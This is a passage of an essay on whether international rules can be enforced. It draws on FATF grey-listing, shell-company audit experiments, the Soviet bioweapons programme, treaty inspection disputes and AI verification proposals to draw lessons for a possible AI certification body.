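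The World Health Organization moved away from fixed levels in the 2020 edition of its safety manual. Laboratories now begin with basic precautions and add others according to the germ and the work they do with it. More countries can comply with this approach, but it requires someone with the expertise to judge the risk. Inspectors can more easily check compliance with a fixed rule, which is also harder to bend. Kazunobu Kojima, who led the revision, told the workshop that some countries had almost no laws or standards on laboratory safety. In those countries, a flexible rule may leave each laboratory director to decide alone.

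### Preparedness and trust in the pandemic

The Global Health Security Index of 2019 was an attempt by experts to measure which countries could contain an outbreak. It scored 195 countries on such things as laboratories, emergency plans and trained staff. The United States came first and Britain second, but both went on to have very high death tolls from COVID-19.

The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), writing in *The Lancet*, compared infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as population density, altitude and the season, and death rates for factors such as the age of the population. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates, but infection rates were lower in countries with less corruption and in those where people trusted their government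 and, especially, one another. Where vaccines were widely available, high-trust countries also vaccinated more people.

The researchers estimated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections. With Denmark's level of trust between people, the reduction would have been about 40 per cent. These figures hold only if trust itself reduces infections, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Trusting societies may differ in other ways, and a government that handles a crisis well may earn trust by doing so. The infection numbers were also estimates, and rough ones where few people could get a test.

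During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States was a capable state without the cohesion that Suleyman's best case assumes. Its political factions disagreed about masks, closures and vaccines, and many people refused to do what officials asked. A preparedness score could show that a plan existed but not whether the public would follow it. The aviation audits concern a regulator and a limited number of companies, so a capable agency can do well in them even in a divided country, whereas controlling an epidemic requires millions of people to change their daily behavior.

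Containment therefore needs more cohesion when more people have to cooperate. A government that licenses ten data centres can inspect each one even if the public distrusts it. If a dangerous model can run on ordinary computers, officials must rely on companies and private citizens to report misuse and install fixes. A strong but distrusted state may then get less cooperation than a poorer state that its people trust more.

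## Whether outside pressure changes practice or only the law

A government that could apply a rule but has other priorities may act if ignoring the rule starts to harm the country. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Trager wants to imitate for AI, has used public lists to create that pressure since 2000. FATF has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone, yet nearly every country has passed laws to meet its standards. It is much less clear that banks, police and the firms that set up companies now behave differently.

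### How listing works

FATF publishes 40 recommendations for countries, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are. Its members account for about 85 per cent of world output. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards, so most governments follow rules they did not write.

Governments check one another's compliance. A team of about five experts from other countries spends around ten working days in the country under review. The team grades the country's law on each recommendation and gives 11 separate grades for effectiveness, which depend on results such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks after the visit and make the final decision on it.

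Bad grades can put a country on a public list. Under the rules described by FATF (2022), a country could face review if it failed 20 of the 40 legal grades or had low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes, among other triggers. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to a plan to fix their problems. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) listed the 22 countries on it in February, from Monaco and Kuwait to Haiti and South Sudan. By the end of October there were 18. The black list is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. For example, FATF asks governments to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

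Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. Finland's financial regulator stresses that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers because of it (FIN-FSA, *International cooperation*, 2026). But banks have their own reasons to withdraw. The political scientist Julia Morse mentioned in a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center that Standard Chartered had paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Suppose a large bank earns $50,000 a year from handling payments for a small bank in a listed country, and the extra checks cost $80,000. The large bank loses money by staying, even if the small bank is honest. Bankers call this kind of withdrawal de-risking.

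### What listing does to laws and money

Morse credits the lists with a rapid change in the law. FATF introduced its present system of lists in February 2010. About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them some six years later. In many listed countries, banking associations, which seldom ask for more regulation, pressed their governments to pass the laws to get the country off the list. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad did the same. There were other pressures, including American diplomacy after the attacks of September 2001, but the banks' lobbying is hard to explain without the lists. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories, and over 60 had made the required reforms and left the process.

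Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks and investors act as unofficial enforcers. In her sample of 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed, listing reduced the money coming in through banks by around 15 per cent. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) repeated the analysis with fuller data and no longer found the effect. One possible reason is that FATF's list adds little to what banks already know, since they consult many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies.

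Two larger studies did find losses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, examined 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing, from 2000 to 2017. It used a machine-learning technique to choose which other influences to adjust for, such as American interest rates and each country's growth. When a country was gray-listed, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $1.9 billion in a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. Inflows tended to recover later. Money also began to leave some countries several quarters before the announcement, which may mean that local investors saw the listing coming, or that the economy was already in trouble for other reasons.

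Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and looked for a sudden break in the figures at the date of publication. They found one, but their estimate of the overall loss was much smaller than the IMF paper's, at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The same $100 billion economy would lose $325 million to $650 million in a quarter. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after they left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The study covers only formal channels, so it would miss money that people moved into cryptocurrency or informal transfer networks.

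Listing probably does cost countries money, though less than the first estimates suggested. Even if it cost nothing, it could still lead countries to pass laws if their finance ministers believed it would be costly. But in that case the threat may stop working once ministers notice that listed neighbours have come to no harm.

The losses that Lagarda and Verastegui found were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF has tried to spare the poorest of these. Since its rules changed in October 2024, it has given priority in its reviews to its own members, high-income countries, and countries whose financial sector exceeds $10 billion. It leaves out the least developed countries unless its members agree that they pose a significant risk, and it may give those it does review two years to improve before deciding whether to list them. FATF (2024) expected the changes to halve the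 number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, called for this easing to be matched by higher standards for the international financial centres that criminals continue to use (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

### Good laws and poor results

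FATF's own grades are the best official evidence on whether the new laws work. By the end of 2021 it had results for 120 countries and territories:

| | Satisfactory laws | Satisfactory effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |
| All, on identifying who really owns a company | 52% | 9% |

The figure for laws had been 36 per cent in 2012, so a decade of pressure more than doubled it. Nobody knows how much effectiveness improved over the same period, because FATF began grading it separately only in the round of evaluations that started in 2013, more than 20 years after its foundation.

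FATF's method somewhat exaggerates the gap. When a country passed a missing law after its evaluation, FATF could raise its legal grade, but its effectiveness grade stayed as it was in the original report. Some of these countries may have since begun to use their new laws. Even so, the pattern matches that in aviation, where African states score far better for their laws than for fixing problems.

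Countries also prepare for the examiners. FATF expects each government to assess its own money-laundering risks. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment in the year before the examiners' visit, which left little time to act on it. FATF's former executive secretary David Lewis complained of a "tick-box" process and said "everyone is doing badly", though some less badly than others.

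The poorest states have the widest gap between law and practice. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that, according to FATF's president in October 2026, 84 per cent of the effectiveness grades in the least developed countries were "low", the worst of four levels. The Democratic Republic of the Congo left FATF's grey list that month after completing its action plan and passing an inspection, although rebels had captured the largest cities in its east less than two years earlier. Officials in the capital can presumably finish much of the plan without controlling the rest of the country.

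The same thing is happening with cryptocurrency, a newer technology. By July 2026, 83 per cent of the jurisdictions that FATF surveyed had passed a law requiring cryptocurrency firms to share information about who is sending and receiving money, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Many of them still had no effective supervision, according to The Tribune's *FATF warns criminals exploiting gaps in virtual asset regulation*.

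### Shopping for an anonymous company

Official grades depend partly on what a government chooses to show visiting assessors. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided this problem by asking for something the rules prohibit, an anonymous shell company. A shell company does no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody has checked who controls it, the police may be unable to trace the money that passes through it. FATF's standards therefore require that the authorities can link every company to its real owner.

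The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 consultants of different nationalities who wanted confidentiality, lower taxes and protection from lawsuits, and asked what identity documents they would need. They emailed each firm twice, at least three months apart. Some of the invented customers looked much riskier than others, and a few hinted at corruption or terrorism. A firm clearly broke the rule if it offered to set up a company without asking for any identification.

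A later paper, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, gives the results for 7,146 of these approaches:

| Response | All countries | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 |
| Refused the business | 747 | 324 |
| Asked for identification | 1,418 | 62 |
| Offered a company without identification | 616 | 274 |

A customer looking for an anonymous company would have had to approach about ten firms in rich OECD democracies, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in tax havens. Firms in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States did especially badly. Of the firms that answered, 42 per cent of those in the United States offered a company without asking for identification, compared with 16 per cent elsewhere.

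The count of approaches favors the United States because it treats silence as compliance. Most American firms never replied, probably because they serve only domestic customers, and their silence does not show that they check customers' identification. A journalist who tried the same thing in 2012 had a similar experience, in which a firm in Belize insisted on identification and one in Delaware did not, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

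From the late 1990s, rich countries and international organisations pressed tax havens to change their laws, and by 2015 many havens had stricter rules on paper than the countries that had pressed them. The pressure seems to have changed practice as well as the law, because a haven that depends on foreign clients can be ruined if foreign banks stop dealing with it, and its regulator has a fairly small industry to watch.

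Findley and colleagues compared the strength of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with how its firms behaved. Places with stronger laws tended to have more compliant firms, but differences in law accounted for only about 17 per cent of the differences in behaviour. The most important exception was the United States, whose laws were much better than its firms' conduct.

These results cast doubt on Suleyman's assumption that strong, competent liberal democracies are the best case for containment. The United States had promoted the international rule and had more than enough officials and money to check who was buying companies. But American states earn fees from registering companies, and in many places anyone could sell companies without a licence. Pressure from abroad was also weaker, because a bank can do without customers in Belize but can hardly stop doing business with the United States.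 Outsiders may therefore have the least influence over the countries best able to apply a rule.

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 new approaches. Governments had passed stricter laws in the meantime, but 10 per cent of approaches produced an offer without identification, compared with just under 9 per cent ten years earlier. The share of firms that asked for properly certified documents fell from about 10 to 6 per cent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so practice may not have worsened, but there was no sign that it had improved.

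Firms also responded to risky and safe customers in much the same way, although FATF's approach depends on treating them differently. The researchers found the same problem with banks, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

One reform of that decade clearly produced compliance only on paper. Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of companies' real owners. The registers did not require proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", as an owner.

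### Undercover tests of more dangerous goods

Testers have found similar gaps in controls on materials that could kill people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained a licence for radioactive material in the name of a company that did not exist. The nuclear regulator tightened its checks, but when the investigators tried again, in work published in 2016, they succeeded in one of three attempts. Somebody had carried out a routine procedure without looking hard enough. A general lack of means or will doesn't explain the failure very well, because the United States has one of the world's most experienced nuclear regulators and nobody there gains from arming a terrorist.

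DNA suppliers have done no better. Biosecurity researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that most of the suppliers they tested had filled orders that screening should have stopped. Some of these companies had promised to screen orders. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft described weaknesses in the screening software itself. The team had first worked with the software's makers, who repaired most of them before publication. Such a test can therefore improve practice directly, while a low grade in a report does so only if a government responds.

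### Lessons for an AI certification body

An AI certification body would find it easier to grade a country's laws than its practice. If FATF's experience is a guide, most countries would meet the legal standard long before they met the standard for practice. A certificate based only on laws could then make matters worse, because companies would sell advanced chips to countries that wrongly appeared safe.

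Advocates can point to the computing data that Trager would collect and to the duties that FATF places on banks as well as governments, which Wagman credits for FATF's influence. There is also a good argument for starting with laws, since a prosecutor cannot charge anyone under a rule that does not exist. FATF itself has moved towards judging results. In the evaluations that began in late 2025, it gives countries with serious weaknesses a list of actions to make their controls more effective within three years (FATF, 2025). Canada, one of the first countries evaluated this way, had satisfactory grades on six of the 11 outcomes and still needed major improvements on the other five, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

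AI may also be easier to supervise than finance. Thousands of firms set up companies for clients and millions of people open bank accounts, but only a few firms can rent out enough chips to train a leading model. The havens' experience suggests that regulators do better when the industry they supervise is small. That advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper.

The answer on fairness is less complete. FATF has an exemption for the least developed countries, and in October 2026 its members went further and agreed to introduce assessments tailored to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). A certification body could copy the exemption, but companies might then build data centres in an exempt country to avoid the rules. Basing the exemption on computing power rather than income would prevent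 this.

The body could grade practice at little cost through covert tests. With a government's permission, it could ask cloud companies to run prohibited work and record which ones refused. If one company in ten would accept, 20 requests to different companies would find at least one offender about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for five requests. A government that refused to allow such tests would give others a reason to doubt its certificate. But the tests work only on businesses that accept outside customers, so they could not reveal what a government's own laboratory was doing.

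## Whether democracies or autocracies keep such rules better

Outsiders can rarely check what a government's own laboratory is doing, so they depend on insiders who are willing to talk. The main reason for trusting democracies is that a scientist there who learns that a ministry is breaking a treaty can go to a newspaper, a legislator or a court, and the ministry will struggle to silence them all.

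In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The two sides could argue in public because officials had talked to reporters.

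Democracies can still keep secrets and break rules. The nuclear treaty required South Korea to report any uranium enrichment to international inspectors, but in 2000 scientists at a state institute enriched a tiny amount without doing so. The government disclosed this in 2004, after accepting stricter inspections. Israel, which never joined the treaty, hid its bomb programme for about two decades. A free press makes such secrets harder to keep, but the people who reveal them can still be punished. After the technician Mordechai Vanunu described the Israeli programme to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

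### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was probably the largest secret breach of any arms treaty. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before governments signed the treaty.

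Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian biotechnology business. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that civilian research never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the defence ministry's laboratories another 15,000. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of receiving the order.

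In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and no local newspaper could investigate. But democracies also failed to look hard enough. Davis writes that Western governments had closed intelligence desks and lost their experts after abandoning their own biological weapons programmes. He adds that a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous" that year, despite the leak.

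The United States suspected a breach for years but had little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. If 50,000 people had worked at Biopreparat for 16 years, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of giving the West convincing evidence, the chance that nobody would do so would have been only about 1 in 3,000. The true chance per person must have been much lower, probably because most employees knew only part of the work and few could travel abroad.

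After the programme was exposed, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, while his military officials habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first elected president, admitted the breach in 1992 and promised to end it, but holding elections had not given Russia's civilian leaders control of its generals. Yeltsin also agreed to let foreigners visit the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg gave his account to Congress.

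Experts still disagree about what the programme achieved. Davis wrote that missiles carrying plague were ready to launch before 1985, but Leitenberg says nobody has found evidence of a long-range missile with a biological warhead.

American openness did not reassure the Soviet Union either. Davis says its leaders did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up biological weapons. Until mid-1971, American agencies encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat.

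### What the statistics can show

Treaty breaches are easier to discover in open countries, which is a problem for any comparison of democracies and autocracies. A researcher counting breaches in 1975, for example, would have recorded the Soviet Union as complying with the ban. If ten democracies and ten autocracies each broke a treaty, and eight of the democracies' breaches came to light but only three of the autocracies', the democracies would appear to cheat more, although both groups had cheated equally.

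There is little direct evidence. Rickard, in *Democratic Differences*, describes a growing literature in which scholars argue that democracies are more likely to keep international agreements. But Schmid, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, writes that nobody had investigated the question systematically. His study surveys 2,000 senior officials in ten countries. Officials carry out most treaties, so their attitudes matter, but a survey cannot show what their governments do in secret.

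Rickard studies trade rules, where breaches are fairly easy to see. She finds that democracies differ widely in how well they keep these rules, and attributes this to how they hold elections. For example, a legislator who represents a single steel town may gain more from an illegal subsidy to its steelworks than one who needs votes from the whole country. Electoral pressure can therefore lead a government to break a treaty as well as to keep it.

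The evidence on nuclear weapons is stronger, although it covers few countries and measures whether they sought a bomb rather than whether they kept a treaty. According to *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), many studies have found that democracies and autocracies are about equally likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The paper argues that these studies went wrong by treating all autocracies alike. Dictators who hold power personally, without a strong party or army leadership to restrain them, are especially likely to want nuclear weapons to protect their regimes.

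This adds to Hymans's argument that such rulers run weapons projects badly. The governments most inclined to break a nuclear limit would then be among the least able to break it, as Iraq and Libya were.

Democracies also choose their treaties differently. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* summarises the first worldwide statistical study of the subject, by Tobias Risse. Democracies supported limits on conventional weapons more than other states did, whoever proposed them, but supported nuclear agreements more only when other democracies had started them. These findings concern support for treaties, not whether states obey them. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, a sensible limit could lose democracies' support because China had proposed it.

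The available statistics therefore provide at most modest evidence that democracies comply better in general, and none measures compliance with a demanding limit on a valuable technology.

### Constitutional limits on inspection

Bostrom imagined a free country whose constitution prevented it from policing a dangerous technology. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a milder version of this problem. The treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors visit a suspected site in another member state. The accused state has no right to refuse, but some constitutions forbid searches without a warrant.

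The drafters required the accused state to give inspectors the greatest access it could, taking into account any constitutional duties on property rights and searches. If it gives less than full access, even for constitutional reasons, it must still make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion some other way, such as by showing the inspectors records or letting them take samples outside a locked room.

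The U.S. Congress, in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, gave the United States much more room than this:

- The owner of a site may refuse entry for any reason. For a routine inspection, the government must then obtain a warrant by showing that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectors chose it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.
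- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- The president may refuse any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security.

The warrants are the easiest of these to defend, because the treaty allows for constitutional limits. But a country that suspects an American site may have learned about it from a spy, and may not want to give a judge the evidence. The rule on samples is harder to justify, since foreign governments have less reason to believe a result that only American laboratories have checked. The president's power to refuse, which remains in the U.S. Code, has no basis in the treaty and could block the inspections that other countries most want.

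Congress worried mainly about industrial secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* reports that the law got through the Senate because of compromises made to protect American companies. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, and a company can sue the US government if inspectors reveal its secrets. Congress passed the law as part of a spending bill of more than 900 pages, about 18 months after the United States had joined the treaty.

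All this happened in public, unlike the Soviet breach, so other members could read the exemptions and complain, but they could also copy them. If every government claimed the right to refuse inspections on national security grounds, challenge inspections would be useless against the states most likely to be hiding something.

### What Bond v. United States decided

The same law led to a dispute over how far a treaty can extend federal power. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's car doors, front door and mailbox, and once gave her a minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

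Assault is normally a matter for state governments. But in 1920 the Supreme Court ruled in *Missouri v. Holland* that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on matters usually left to the states. Bond argued that this ruling could not justify her prosecution.

The Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction in 2014. Six of the nine justices held that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault and would have had to say so clearly if it had, so they did not need to decide whether the Constitution allowed such a law. The other three thought that the law did cover what Bond had done, but that the treaty power could not support it. The Court left the 1920 ruling in place, though these three openly opposed using it to justify such a law.

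*Bond* is probably not a serious obstacle to controlling large AI data centres. Congress can regulate business across state lines without relying on a treaty, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this power was not at issue in the case. The decision might matter more if a treaty required the government to police what people did with AI models on their own computers. Congress would at least have to state clearly that the law covered such use.

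### The inspection protocol of 2001

The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, so in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and site visits. By July 2001, they had a 218-page draft, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states were willing to use it as the basis for an agreement. The United States then rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

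In *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A limited number of recognisable factories make the ingredients for chemical weapons, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Governments would declare a nearly random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those declared. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley considered these countries the least likely to be making weapons.

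Mahley also said that visits could expose trade secrets and details of American defences against germ weapons. Even the layout of a factory can show a competitor how a company keeps its costs down. He added that parts of the draft made Senate approval unlikely. Six weeks later, the reports about the CIA's bomblet suggested what inspectors might have found in the American programme.

His point about numbers is serious, and it would apply to AI if small groups of chips became dangerous. It does not depend on whether the country under inspection is a democracy. Other countries were obstacles too, since some delegations wanted governments to abolish their separate export controls once the protocol took effect. But the American decision ended the negotiations, and the treaty still had no inspectors more than two decades later.

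### Changes of government

In a democracy, a newly elected government can also abandon agreements its predecessor made. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but in practice a president can leave one without asking the Senate. In 2018 the United States left the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which was not a formal treaty, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020.

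Russia's record is no better. In 2023 it suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. It also left a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that year. So a leader can abandon an agreement even after decades in power without a real election.

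New governments sometimes save agreements too. In 2021, the new Biden administration extended New START for five years, days before it was due to expire, in one of its first acts on national security, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. In her 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Gorbachev's rise fits her argument, since under him the Soviet Union accepted inspections it had long refused.

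Some hawks have the opposite complaint about democracies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Both complaints can be true of the same country. A partner might find the United States reluctant under one president to admit that a treaty has failed, and eager under the next to leave one that works.

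### Why inspections can threaten security

American objections to inspectors resemble those of much more closed countries. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Limiting weapons saves both sides money, so rivals should agree to limits whenever they can verify them. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also discover where a country is weak. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

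These requirements can conflict. Suppose a country gains 10 units if it cheats unnoticed and loses 30 if it is caught, so it will not cheat if the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. Suppose also that this chance equals the share of its military sites open to inspectors, and that the country thinks opening more than 40 per cent would be unsafe. Any share between 25 and 40 per cent then deters cheating at a level the country considers safe. But if the gain from cheating rises to 50 units, inspectors must have access to more than 62.5 per cent of the sites, which is more than the country thinks it can safely open.

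In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing useful except whether a country is complying. Inspectors could then look everywhere. The temptation to cheat prevents agreement only when looking everywhere would endanger the inspected country.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of the presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, and of the office that had hidden the programmes and also ran his personal security. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, which helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

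Democracies have acted on the same fear. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because they would have shown how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it. Limits on battleships were possible because spies and newspapers could see the ships under construction, so no country had to admit inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised that they could not accept such visits at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much more limited access. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

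Closed countries usually have more to lose from inspections. A government that hides economic troubles, corruption or quarrels within its army may fear that inspectors will learn something useful to its domestic or foreign enemies. In the example above, such a government might consider it unsafe to open more than 15 per cent of its sites, which would rule out an agreement even if the gain from cheating were only 10. Outsiders already know more about an open country, so they need fewer inspectors there. They would need no inspectors at all if newspapers and satellites alone gave them a 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating.

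This difference in openness also makes bargaining harder. During the Cold War, American officials thought that Moscow could learn about the United States just by reading what it published, so they wanted inspections to offset that advantage. The Soviet Union resisted inspections in order to keep it. Coe and Vaynman expect two open rivals to reach agreements more easily than other pairs, but they leave testing this to future research. Their case studies show that governments often worried about exposing secrets, but it is harder to show that they would otherwise have reached an agreement, because they also distrusted each other for other reasons.

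### AI rules in 2026

Checking compliance without exposing secrets is especially hard in AI, because a company's trained models and code run on the same chips that inspectors would need to examine. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that work like the sensor at the missile factory. For example, a device could record the data passing between chips or the power they use, and confirm what a company had declared without showing anyone its model. They think such methods could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

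The United States wanted inspections more than the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, and it would probably want them more than China would now, because journalists, investors and local officials already reveal a good deal about American data centres. But American companies have the leading models, so they have more to lose if an inspector steals one.

Neither democracies nor autocracies have yet placed firm domestic limits on the most powerful AI. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that nothing in the one-page accord is legally binding. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of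 controls and audits, but they commit only to meeting regularly to set standards.

The American federal and state governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A foreign government negotiating with Washington could not be sure which American rules, including stricter state laws, would still exist in a few years.

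The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and critical infrastructure, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay followed a public legislative process, so anyone could see what had changed. But it shows that a capable group of democracies can pass a demanding law and then put off applying it.

When Suleyman contrasted China's civilian and military tracks in 2023, he had in mind draft civilian rules that went far beyond anything in the West. The final rules, which took effect that August, were narrower. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China, and exempt companies and laboratories that develop such technology without offering it to the public. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Neither set of rules would cover a dangerous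 model that a military laboratory kept to itself. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so autocracies are not alone in having two tracks.

Competition between countries may matter more than type of government in whether they keep such rules. Baker and colleagues observed that both American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from stricter proposals for large-scale AI because each side feared falling behind the other.

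The type of government still affects what happens when somebody notices a breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the easiest forms of verification to set up, since they require no new technology, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. An American engineer who reported a secret training run might lose a job or face prosecution for revealing classified information. A Chinese engineer would also need a safe way to contact the verifiers and, like Pasechnik, might have to leave the country to make the report.

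## Who acts when a state breaks the rules

An engineer's report of a secret training run matters only if other governments act on it. Most arms treaties leave that decision to their members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists inspecting nuclear facilities and verifying that countries keep to the nuclear treaty among the core powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the only penalty it can impose itself is to withdraw its help.

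Punishment also hurts the countries that impose it. For example, American officials have been moving towards restrictions on Chinese AI models, but a ban would disrupt American businesses as well as Chinese ones. These models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

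Punishing a state that breaks the rules is itself a cooperation problem, because each country would rather leave the job to the others. Suppose ten countries could impose sanctions. Each country that takes part loses 2 units but makes all ten safer by half a unit. If all ten take part, each gains 5 units of safety and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A country that stays out while the other nine act gains 4.5 units and loses nothing.

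### When cheating pays

A state has reason to comply if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × chance that others act together × penalty.

Suppose a state that cheats keeps its gain even if it is punished. The chance of detection is 50 per cent, the chance that other states then act together to punish it is 20 per cent, and the penalty is ten times the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain (0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1), so the state is indifferent between complying and cheating.

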